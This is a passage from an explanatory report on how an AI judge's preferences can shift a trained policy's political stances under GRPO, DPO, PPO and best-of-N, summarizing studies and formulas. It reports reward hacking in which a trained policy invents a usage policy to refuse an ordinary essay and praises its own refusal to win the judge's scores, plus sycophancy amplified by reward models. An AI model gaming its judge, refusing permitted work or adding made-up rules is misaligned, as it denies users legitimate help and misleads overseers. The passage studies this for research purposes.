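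Two analyses of GRPO with noisy pass-or-fail graders support this. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the sign of the grader's signal determines the direction of learning, while the noise determines its speed. When the signal is zero, the policy drifts. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adds that if the penalty stays fixed, training with random grading errors also ends with less improvement than training with a clean reward. These analyses concern right and wrong answers, but the same reasoning suggests that noise will usually make a stance shift smaller than the ideal formula predicts. Because of the drift, a single run can also change the model's stance a little even when the judge has no leaning.

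### What GRPO does to a very small gap

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which can remove the size of the gap between them from the calculation. Suppose four supporting answers score 7.001 and four opposing answers score 7.000. The mean is 7.0005 and the standard deviation is 0.0005, so the standardized rewards, called *advantages*, are +1 for the supporting answers and −1 for the opposing ones. They would be the same if the scores were 8 and 7.

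*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the general formula for groups with only two reward values. If a share q of the answers in a group get the higher reward, those answers have an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and the rest have −√(q/(1 − q)). When one answer in eight takes the preferred stance, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. Training therefore reinforces a rare but preferred stance especially strongly each time it appears.

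This assumes that only stance affects the score. If other factors add noise with a standard deviation of 2, then in a large, evenly split group the total standard deviation is 2.01, and the average advantages of the two stances differ by 0.405 / 2.01, or 0.20, instead of 2. The risk of enlarging a small preference is therefore greatest on prompts where the answers are otherwise about equally good, which may become more common as the policy improves. On those prompts, GRPO magnifies whatever differences remain, which may be random. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that prompts with little reward variance get disproportionately noisy updates.

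GRPO also changes where training comes to rest. Vojnovic and Yun work out the policies that GRPO would leave unchanged, ignoring its limit on the size of each step, and find that they don't follow the exponential formula. The reasons are the standardization and a form of the KL penalty that behaves differently during optimization. For very large groups in which only stance affects the score, their result for an evenly split starting policy simplifies to

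final support = 1/2 + 1 / (2 × √(1 + 1/β²)).

The gap doesn't appear in it. For groups of two, the advantage records only which answer scored higher, so the final share depends on how consistently the judge prefers support. Their formulas give these final shares from an even split:

| Training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal policy, gap of 0.405 | 60% | 88% | 98% | >99.9% |
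| GRPO in pairs, support wins 60% of mixed pairs | 55% | 71% | 81% | 91% |
| GRPO in pairs, support always wins | 71% | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| GRPO in very large groups, only stance matters | 85% | 99% | 99.8% | >99.9% |

GRPO can enlarge a preference less than the ideal formula predicts, or much more. It enlarges a 60% preference less than predicted when the judge is inconsistent and responses are scored in groups of two. When the judge's scores differ only by stance, it turns even the slightest preference into near-unanimity. How close training comes to either case depends on how much the scores vary for reasons other than stance, so an audit needs to measure that variation as well as the gap in scores between stances.

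Shrinking the judge's scores therefore doesn't help. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that their scale does matter if training subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies as the step that changes what training optimizes.

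The change can also improve the policy in other ways. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 user prompts with a reward model as the judge. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts from ArenaHard. The researchers think the division hurts quality because it magnifies tiny, noisy differences in reward. They didn't measure political stances, so any benefit there is predicted but untested.

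### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling has its own version of the theorem. Define an answer's reward quantile as the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than it does. Shapira and colleagues show that selection changes the average of a trait by

N × covariance(trait, quantile^(N − 1)).

This formula, unlike the one for training, describes the procedure exactly, as long as there are no ties. Because it uses quantiles, the size of the gap affects the result only by changing the order of the answers.

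If supporting answers always outscore opposing ones, the system returns an opposing answer only when all N answers oppose. Starting from an even split, support rises to 75% with N = 2, 94% with N = 4 and 99.6% with N = 8, even if the scores differ by only a thousandth of a point. This can happen with a reward model trained on the 60% judge's comparisons. The judge's choices vary, but the reward model gives each answer a fixed score, so it scores the supporting answer higher every time when two answers are otherwise equal.

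Differences in quality greatly weaken the effect. If they follow a bell curve and are large enough that the supporting answer wins only 60% of mixed pairs, support reaches just 55% with N = 2, about 63% with N = 8 and about 70% with N = 64. Noise doesn't cancel out here, although it would in the ideal trained policy.

Selection and training can be compared using the KL divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that best-of-N moves the answer distribution by at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 for N = 8. Moving from an even split to 88% support takes a divergence of 0.33 if nothing else changes. The limit for eight answers therefore allows a large change of stance, though most of the movement may go toward better writing instead.

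### When the prediction fails

A policy that almost always takes one side will change little at first. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even split but only 0.0099 when 1% of answers support rent control. The change may be even smaller than the formula gives, because training can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. If one answer in 1,000 supports it, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a supporting answer. A neutral judge will not correct a lopsided policy either, because answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio however weak the penalty is, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out.

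Rare, very high rewards can reverse the prediction. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which one group of answers has the higher average reward but the other has a few exceptional scores. For example, suppose every supporting answer scores 1, while 99% of opposing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Supporting answers then score 0.97 higher on average. From an even split, support rises to 70% at β = 1, then falls to 60% at β = 2 and 20% at β = 3, because the exceptional opposing answers come to dominate the exponential average. Someone who tested only a weakly trained policy would predict the wrong direction for a strongly trained one.

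It is uncertain how often judges give such extreme scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for extreme scores in reward models and found that the score distributions were consistent with light tails, meaning that very high scores quickly become rare. They warn that future sources of reward may not have light tails. An auditor can check for the problem by calculating the effective gap at several values of β to see whether its sign changes.

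Training may also stop long before it reaches the ideal policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a reward model gives similar scores to the answers a policy is likely to write, ordinary policy-gradient training improves the reward very slowly, however accurately the reward model ranks those answers. The paper's lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If stance were the only source of variance, a gap one tenth as large would cut the variance to one hundredth and raise that bound about 4.6 times. Without GRPO's division, a tiny gap may have little effect within a normal training run.

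The ideal formula also treats each prompt separately, while a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training the policy on questions about rent control may change its answers about zoning or the minimum wage, and the formula can't predict that.

### When one side gets better answers

The covariance theorem does not explain why supporting answers score higher. Rewards from a judge with no opinion on rent control will still increase the policy's support for it if the policy writes better answers for that side, perhaps because its pretraining data contained more good arguments for rent control.

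Return to the starting policy whose supporting answers scored 0.6 higher, with 0.405 of that due to the judge's opinion. The remaining 0.195 comes from differences such as length and quality. At β = 5, starting from an even split, the formula gives:

| Judge | Total gap | Support after training |
|---|---|---|
| Favors support | 0.600 | 95% |
| No opinion | 0.195 | 73% |
| Favors opposition equally strongly | −0.210 | 26% |

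Support would rise from 50% to 73% even if the judge had no opinion. By the swap test, the judge's opinion accounts for the 69-point difference between the first and last rows. The effects of quality and opinion add up in the reward gap but not in percentage points. Quality alone would raise support by 23 points and opinion alone by 38, but together they raise it by only 45 because support has less room to rise as it nears 100%.

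*BA-DPO* (2026) separates the two in a similar way, for a method that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. It splits an answer's score into a quality part, which is the score the same answer would get without some attribute, and a *tilt*, the extra score for having the attribute. The quality part cancels when two answers differ only in the attribute, as in an audit's matched pairs. If both answers have the attribute or both lack it, the tilt cancels instead, so pairs with the same stance show how strongly the judge rewards quality.

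If the shift happens because the policy's answers for the opposing side are weak, developers won't stop it by correcting the judge's opinion, but they might by teaching the policy to argue that side better.

### Do measured gaps predict behavior?

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says the answer is probably yes. For each prompt, the researchers told a model to write 64 answers supporting the user's stance and 64 putting factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

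The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on a minority of prompts, roughly 30–40%. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on those with a negative gap, as the theory predicts. They also found that a policy trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, was more sycophantic than its supervised starting point.

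The best-of-N result follows partly from the setup, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But it does show that gaps measured on one model's answers carried over to another's. The PPO comparison had no second run with the opposite reward, so it can't show how much of the change the gap caused. The gaps may also partly reflect style, because the instruction to support the user could have made answers more encouraging or assertive. The researchers didn't control for length or the strength of sentiment.

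The experiments also tested only the direction of the change, and they used questions with correct answers and reward models trained on human preferences. Testing the amplification table would require training policies at several values of β against an AI judge with a known gap on a contested question.

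## What training experiments show about shifts in stance

A model usually learns what its judge rewards, often more thoroughly than the developers want. Whether it also adopts the judge's opinions seems to depend mostly on how much the rewards differ between answers that take different stances. In the most detailed study of stances so far, ordinary preference data changed models' views fairly little, but data built from answers with opposing stances changed some by as much as 90 percentage points.

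### How far policies follow their judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set up what became the standard experiment on training against an imperfect judge. Paying people to score the policy at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This large model labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90,000 of the labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

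The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. The large model's score followed simple curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data, the curves are

best-of-N: score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: score = d × (a − b × ln d).

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b). At twice that distance it returns to zero, so the answers are no better than the starting policy's. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted their results for N up to 60,000.

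Larger training judges raised the peak in the large model's score, but a KL penalty didn't. At any distance from the starting policy, the score was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs when models are trained directly on preference pairs, without a reward model.

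The study of reasoning judges by Liu, Yu and colleagues updated this design. They had gpt-oss-120b score about 164,000 answers on a scale of 0 to 9 and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned in writing before scoring. The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, and scored their answers to 1,000 new prompts with both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b.

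Training with the judges that didn't reason gave much the same result that Gao and colleagues found. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell steeply. Larger judges delayed the fall. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 didn't prevent it, and neither did giving the judge a rubric for each prompt.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores kept rising, but the higher scores didn't mean better answers. After about 1,100 training steps, one Llama model answered a request for an essay on good habits by refusing, inventing a usage policy that forbade such essays, and adding a note that it had been right to refuse. Liu and colleagues checked 100 of its outputs and found the same strategy in all of them. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this model's creative writing to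 that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

A judge's initial agreement with gpt-oss-120b was a poor predictor of how gpt-oss-120b would score the policies trained on that judge. On a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet gpt-oss-120b's scores fell for the policies trained on the first judge and rose for those trained on the second.

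Neither study measured opinions, but they show that about a thousand steps can be enough for a policy to find and exploit a judge's preferences. There is therefore no general reason to expect training to miss a clear preference for one stance. However, a falling score from the outside judge reveals only differences between the two judges, and these small judges would probably share the large judge's opinions because they had learned from its labels.

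The invented refusals can also distort counts of stances. A refusal to discuss rent control counts as neutral, so measured support can fall because the trained model has stopped answering.

### Earlier claims about feedback and politics

The claim that feedback training changes a model's political views goes back to two papers. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported that models expressed stronger political views after more training on human feedback. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers with American survey data and found that models tuned with human feedback leaned toward the views of liberal and well-educated people.

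Both papers concern human feedback, not AI judges. When researchers compare a base model with a finished one, the difference also includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Later work that separates the stages attributes much more of the difference to SFT, at least with ordinary preference data. This weakens the inference that the feedback stage caused what the earlier papers observed in finished models, though it doesn't refute the observations.

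### Which stage sets a model's stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' stances through both stages of training. They started with base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion), which had no instruction training. At regular points in training, they had each model answer 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o labeled the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing.

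The SFT runs used either WildChat, a set of about 256,000 real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, about 47,000 instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. The choice of dataset had a large effect on the models' stances. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers by 38 points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

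These changes matched the stances in the training data. About 72% of the WildChat conversations related to the test questions were neutral, while most of the related Alpaca examples took the supporting side. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals and the rest were balanced answers. A large part of the "neutral stance" that models learned from WildChat was therefore a habit of declining to answer.

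The researchers then trained the models on preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. They used 60,908 pairs from UltraFeedback, which has AI-generated ratings, and the same number from HH-RLHF, which compares answers on helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared three algorithms. PPO trains a reward model on the pairs and then trains the policy on its scores, with a KL penalty. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting policy. *SimPO* also learns directly from the pairs, but it uses the average log-probability per token and a fixed target margin between the two answers, and it doesn't compare the policy with the starting one.

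This is how UltraFeedback changed the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat, in percentage points of support / neutral / opposition:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 / −5 / +1 | +7 / −13 / +6 | +11 / −10 / 0 |
| Immigration | +11 / −10 / 0 | +2 / −12 / +10 | +18 / −17 / −1 |
| Climate change action | +20 / −18 / −1 | +1 / −10 / +10 | +27 / −24 / −3 |

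Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal and report similar trends with HH-RLHF. Some of the changes in the table are minimal, but the 27-point increase in support for climate action is large enough that an auditor who saw it in a finished model would want to know where it came from.

One likely source of the shift is that raters penalize refusals, which has little to do with opinions about climate change. The share of neutral answers fell on every topic with every algorithm, and many of this model's neutral answers were probably refusals it had learned from WildChat. Raters who value helpfulness tend to mark refusals down, and this can bring out a leaning the model already had, even when the rater is neutral. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include a run on UltraFeedback with the raters' stance preference reversed.

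According to the researchers, the changes were small because the chosen and rejected answers rarely differed in stance. They had GPT-4o estimate how likely each answer was to be supporting, neutral or opposing, then calculated the distance between the two estimates in each pair, which was close to zero for most pairs. The answers often differed only in style or tone, so a model could learn little about stance from them.

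### Reversing the labels

To test that explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that did differ in stance. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one set of runs they always labeled the supporting answer as chosen, and in the other they reversed the labels and kept everything else the same.

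That is close to a swap test, with labels in place of a judge. The table gives the change in the stance the labels favored, again in percentage points and for the Llama model that started from WildChat. "S" marks runs where the labels favored support, and "O" marks runs where they favored opposition.

| Topic | PPO, S | PPO, O | DPO, S | DPO, O | SimPO, S | SimPO, O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
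| Abortion | −1 | +1 | +84 | +90 | +43 | 0 |
| Economic and social policy | −2 | +6 | +77 | +63 | +34 | +1 |
| Immigration | 0 | +8 | +53 | +46 | +15 | +2 |
| Climate change action | +5 | +4 | +44 | +57 | +24 | +2 |
| Death penalty | 0 | +14 | +30 | +81 | −1 | −1 |

DPO moved the model strongly in both directions. On abortion, the same starting model became 84 points more supportive under one set of labels and 5 points less supportive under the other, a difference of 89 points due to the labels. SimPO had a moderate effect when the labels favored support and almost none when they favored opposition. PPO barely moved the model on most topics.

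The 46-point figure for immigration is the rise in opposition, according to the paper's appendix, although the main text presents it as a change in support. Support fell by 6 points in that run and neutral answers by 40.

The paper also says that DPO strongly reinforces a stance the starting policy already favors but only partly moves the policy toward one it doesn't. The immigration result fits that description, but the results for abortion and the death penalty don't, since opposition rose by 90 and 81 points and must have become the dominant stance. A policy's existing views therefore may not protect it from this kind of training.

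Differences in learning rate make it hard to tell how much of the contrast between the algorithms comes from the algorithms themselves. The researchers used a rate of 0.00001 for DPO and 0.0000005 for both PPO and SimPO, so each DPO update could be about 20 times as large. They took these settings from earlier work on each method, which makes the comparison realistic, but it doesn't show that DPO would still move stances most if all three had used the same learning rate.

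PPO sometimes has a larger effect. Starting from a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, PPO with labels favoring opposition raised opposition by 35 points on abortion, 37 on immigration, 42 on climate action and 54 on economic and social policy. The appendix lists identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models. This must be a copying error for at least one of them, so it's unclear which model the numbers describe. Unless they are wrong for both, they contradict the paper's general statement that PPO largely preserves the stances from SFT.

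There is also reason for caution about the paper's statement that a smaller β leads to less drift in DPO. In DPO, β is the weight on staying close to the starting policy, so a smaller β means stronger optimization and should allow more drift. If the labels imply a reward gap between two answers, the ideal DPO policy changes their log-odds by the gap divided by β. The paper does report the expected direction for PPO. Its statement about DPO could be true of a short run, because DPO's gradient is also proportional to β and a very small value can slow learning. Lowering β to preserve a model's stances would still be a mistake.

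### What the covariance theorem explains

When training is weak, the covariance theorem implies that a stance's share changes by roughly β × p(1 − p) × gap, where β is the optimization strength and p is the starting share. The change is small if any of the three factors is small.

UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF probably contained too few pairs in which the two answers took different political sides. Suppose 2% of 60,000 pairs did, and the rater picked support in 60% of those. That leaves 1,200 pairs across all political topics, 720 favoring support and 480 favoring opposition. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. They were measuring general quality, and a reward model might learn a simple political cue from fewer examples. Still, the reward model could easily fail to learn so sparse a preference, and then the policy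 would never train on it.

PPO's failure on the synthetic pairs needs a different explanation, because those pairs contained a very large difference in stance. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the failure to the KL penalty, and in their tests a lower penalty weight allowed larger shifts. But they used a weight of 0.05, which corresponds to an optimization strength of 20. At that strength, even the 60% judge's gap of 0.405 would multiply the odds of support by about 3,300 in the ideal policy. The synthetic labels always favored the same side, so the reward model presumably learned a much larger gap. If training had come near the ideal policy, the shift would have been almost total.

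So the PPO runs must have stopped far short of it. One likely reason is the low learning rate. Another is that PPO learns only from answers the policy writes itself, and on abortion most of those would have been neutral. DPO cut the neutral share on that topic by 86 points, so at least 86% of the WildChat model's answers were neutral to begin with. The reward model had trained on pairs where one answer supported and the other opposed, so it had little basis for ranking neutral answers by stance. DPO learns from the answers in the dataset, so it can teach a policy to oppose abortion even if the policy almost never does so on its own.

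This also fits the larger PPO shifts from the Alpaca model, whose outputs took a side more often, but it doesn't explain why those shifts were so lopsided. When the labels favored support, PPO raised support by 11 points at most.

On immigration, support rose by 7 points in one run and fell by 35 in the run with reversed labels. DPO raised support by 28 points from the same start, so support began at 72% or lower, and a ceiling can't explain the small rise. If the two reward models had been mirror images, a push that raised support by 7 points in one run should have lowered it by about 8 points at most in the other. If the figures are right, reversing the labels didn't simply reverse the reward, so it is safest to measure the reward gap on the policy's own answers instead of inferring it from the training labels.

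The weak results are only partly reassuring for someone training against an AI judge. A judge's preference for one stance may have little effect while the policy gives neutral answers, or while competing answers take the same stance. Both conditions can change even if the judge stays the same, for instance if developers switch to SFT data that contains more opinions.

### Evidence from Gemini

The models in *Value Drifts* are small and were trained more simply than a commercial chatbot. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports a similar pattern in much larger models. The researchers trained pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data, then compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

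The two versions of Gemini behaved similarly. The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task with a timing script the model couldn't edit, in which another model checked for cheating. The researchers also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymized user prompts and had a model flag various behaviors. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-related properties come from pretraining and SFT together, which surprised them.

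None of the listed tests concerned political stances, so the result applies to shifts caused by an AI judge only by analogy. Google DeepMind also warns against extending it to other model families or future versions of Gemini. One reader of the company's post suggested that its reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, in which case the finding would reflect that training more than reinforcement learning in general. Another asked whether "SFT" here included imitating the outputs of a model that had been given special instructions.

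That question matters for opinions too. If the example answers come from a model that has already trained against a judge, the new policy can pick up the judge's preferences through SFT, and comparing the policy before and after reinforcement learning will miss them. Such traits are also hard to remove. A follow-up from Google DeepMind, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), reports that removing examples with an undesirable property from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

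### When the reward is about politics

Other experiments show that reinforcement learning can change a model's political answers a good deal when the reward depends on them. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO to treat the two sides of politics alike. In a typical test, the model has to criticize both Obama and Reagan, and the two answers are then compared.

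The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. For each topic, it first wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. It then placed each answer from the model being trained on a scale from 1 to 5 between those two, and the midpoint earned the highest reward. A separate reward for helpfulness kept the model from scoring well by hedging or refusing. The training used only about 500 prompts for each of the two aims.

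The researchers graded the results with GPT-5.5 so that the training judge wasn't assessing a model trained on its own rewards. After training, consistency of framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and consistency of helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. The trained model also valued different groups of people more equally when forced to choose which to save, a task outside its training.

This experiment shows that training on an AI judge's scores can affect political content more than *Value Drifts* might suggest. However, the reward was aimed at political framing, whereas the usual worry is about a slight, unintended preference. It also targeted balance rather than one side. An answer counted as balanced if Gemini 3.1 Pro placed it halfway between two answers it had written itself. If that midpoint was off-center, the policy learned to be off-center too, and GPT-5.5 would reveal this only if it placed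 the center somewhere other than where Gemini did.

*Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) also applies GRPO to political opinions. It rewards a model for reasoning its way to the answers that particular people or parties gave in surveys. The target opinions are therefore known in advance, and no AI judge is involved.

### The nearest thing to opposed judges

The direct test would be to train copies of one model against AI judges with opposed political opinions. There is no known published experiment of this kind from 2026. The closest substitute is an experiment in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026), which uses simulated Democrats and Republicans in place of the judges.

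The researchers took 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, each choosing one of the listed options. A simulated user then preferred an answer that chose the option most popular in the user's party and rejected one that chose the least popular. The researchers trained one copy of the model on feedback from 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and another with those proportions reversed. Where the parties' rankings are opposed, this feedback is like that of a judge that takes one side 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2.

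After DPO training, the researchers gave both copies 160 new questions with large differences between the parties:

| Model | Questions answered differently by the two copies |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

These are averages over five runs. In every run of every model, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback chose answers that were more popular with Democrats on average. For a single model, this would happen in all five runs by chance about 3% of the time.

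Some of the disagreement is probably random, because two copies trained on identical feedback would also differ a little. The main experiment had no such pair, but a smaller test with Qwen2.5-0.5B gives a rough estimate. When both copies drew their feedback from the whole population, they differed on 3.8% of questions, compared with 31.9% when each had its own party's feedback. This was one run with a very small model, so it can't establish how much of the disagreement is random in the other models.

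The copies disagreed much more after stronger training, as the theory predicts. With a weaker version of the training, they differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3.8% for Mistral, hardly more than one might expect from chance. More feedback on the same questions also pushed the copies further apart. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B test, increasing the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50 raised the disagreement from 20.6% to 32.9%, although the users' opinions didn't become any more extreme.

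The shift also spread to topics that the training had left out, though how far it spread varied a lot from one model to another. Törnberg and colleagues removed one policy area at a time from the training questions and tested the models on that area alone. The two Qwen2.5-1.5B copies still disagreed on 34–40% of questions, depending on the wording of the prompt, and kept at least about two thirds of their partisan difference. Mistral showed a stable partisan difference mainly on economic policy and welfare. The GPT-OSS copies disagreed, but not always along party lines.

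The researchers designed the experiment to make an effect visible and don't offer it as an estimate of what happens in commercial systems. The feedback was far more one-sided than a 60% judge's, the questions were the most partisan available, and the models picked from a list of options instead of writing full answers. The simulated users considered only which option the model chose, while a real judge also reacts to length, tone and evidence. The PPO results also suggest that a clear preference in the labels can have very little effect on the policy.

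## Transfer through text that never mentions the opinion

Removing every contested question from the training prompts doesn't guarantee a neutral policy if the judge has political opinions. Törnberg and colleagues found shifts even on areas of public policy they had left out, though their training questions were all political. In two other experiments from 2026, the policies wrote only numbers or invented words during training, and some still moved toward one of the judge's preferences on an unrelated subject. Most of the shifts were very small, and the preferences concerned animals and manners. But a reader could not have detected the shifts from the training text, so an auditor has to look for them in the finished policy.

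The effect is related to *subliminal learning*, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in models trained by imitation in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on number sequences written by a copy of the model that had been prompted to love owls. The fine-tuned model then named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A judge passes less information to the policy, because the policy writes its own text and gets only labels or scores from the judge.

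### Preference labels on lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B as the policy and another as the judge. The policy had no special instructions, and for each prompt it continued a short series of numbers in five different ways. The judge had a system prompt telling it, for example, that it loved cats and thought about them all the time.

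The researchers didn't ask the judge for a verdict. They calculated how probable each list was under the judge, once with the cat prompt and once with a neutral prompt, and scored the list by the difference:

score = log-probability with the cat prompt − log-probability with the neutral prompt.

The highest-scoring list became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring list became the rejected one. The researchers trained the policy on these labels with SFT, which used only the chosen lists, or with DPO, which used both. They also trained a version with the labels swapped. They then asked the trained models 50 multiple-choice questions about their favorite animal, with cat, lion, panda, penguin and phoenix as the options.

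If the labels carry the judge's preference, the model trained on normal labels should favor the judge's animal more than the model trained on swapped labels does. The table shows the difference between the two models, apparently in percentage points of probability. In the second round, the trained models wrote new lists and the judge labeled those.

| Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
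| SFT, first round | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| SFT, second round | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| DPO, first round | 13.3 | 13.2 | 1.4 |
| DPO, second round | 8.2 | 9.6 | 0.2 |

Over repeated rounds, the effect strengthened with SFT but weakened with DPO for all three animals, although the paper's abstract describes it as strengthening. The panda results were weak throughout. After the first round of DPO, the model trained with normal labels gave the panda a higher probability than the model trained with swapped labels did on only 52% of the questions. After the second round, that fell to 42%. Magistrali and colleagues suggest that the judge's initial preference for an animal may matter, but they don't have an explanation.

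The paper's margins of error reflect only the number of questions, not how much the results would vary between repeated training runs. That variation can be large, as the second experiment shows.

Subtracting the neutral score also makes this setup unlike ordinary training, because it removes almost everything else that affects a list's probability, such as how typical the list looks, so the preference for cats stands out. The researchers also tried a more realistic judge, which read two lists and picked the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". When the judge got its preference only from the system prompt, the model with normal labels beat the swapped model on 0% of the cat questions, 12% of the lion questions and 34% of the panda questions. A judge with no effect should give about 50%, so 0% is a complete reversal, although the paper describes these results as robustness to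 the transfer. With judges fine-tuned to love the animal, the figure was 58–84% for lions and pandas but 0–2% for cats.

### Ordinary GRPO with paired judges

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) dropped the neutral score and trained Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B with standard GRPO. Each policy wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.14. The judge was the same model as the policy, with a favorite animal added by a system prompt or by fine-tuning, and the reward was the log-probability it assigned to a list. GRPO standardized the rewards in groups of eight, and any list that contained one of the animals' names got the lowest reward in its group. Training ran for 80 steps with a KL penalty.

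Every run had a twin with the same starting weights and the same prompts, but with a judge that favored a different animal. To compare a sloth judge with a lemur judge, the researchers measured the policy's *preference margin*, the log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur", averaged over 40 test items. They then calculated

transfer = ½ × (change in margin under the sloth judge − change in margin under the lemur judge).

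This is close to a swap test, and the twin turned out to be essential. In one set of Llama runs on number lists, the margin fell by an average of 0.59 under the sloth judge and by 0.77 under the lemur judge. Most of the change was common to both runs, and the transfer was 0.09 in the direction of the judges' preferences. Without the lemur runs, it would have seemed that a judge favoring sloths had taught the policy to prefer lemurs.

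Kim and Choi combined two policies, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 combinations, which they call cells. They excluded two cells because the starting policy wrote too few valid lists. For each of the other 46, they trained between 8 and 28 pairs of twins.

Seventeen cells showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, a threshold meant to keep chance results to about 5% of the positive findings. An eighteenth narrowly missed that threshold but met the researchers' own threshold of 10%. The policies moved toward their judges' animals in all 18 cells, six of which used lists containing only numbers. The other 28 cells showed no clear effect. This doesn't rule out an effect, especially in the 11 cells that had only eight pairs of runs.

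The rule against animal names didn't block hints. In one cell, 13–18% of the lists from the first 16 steps contained words such as "squishy" and "goo", which were more common under the judge that favored slugs. But excluding this cell still leaves the other 17 positive cells.

The transfer averaged 0.035 across the 18 cells, which changes the ratio between the probabilities of the two names by a factor of exp(2 × 0.035), or 1.07. If a policy gave the two animals equal probability after training with one judge, its twin trained with the other judge would give that judge's animal about 51.7% of their combined probability. When Bhatia and colleagues trained on answers with opposing stances, DPO moved some stances by more than 80 percentage points. A judge's preference on the subject of the answers is therefore a much bigger concern than a preference transferred through text that never mentions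 it.

### From the judge's scores to the policy's answers

To explain why only some cells showed transfer, Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, and transfer can fail at any of them.

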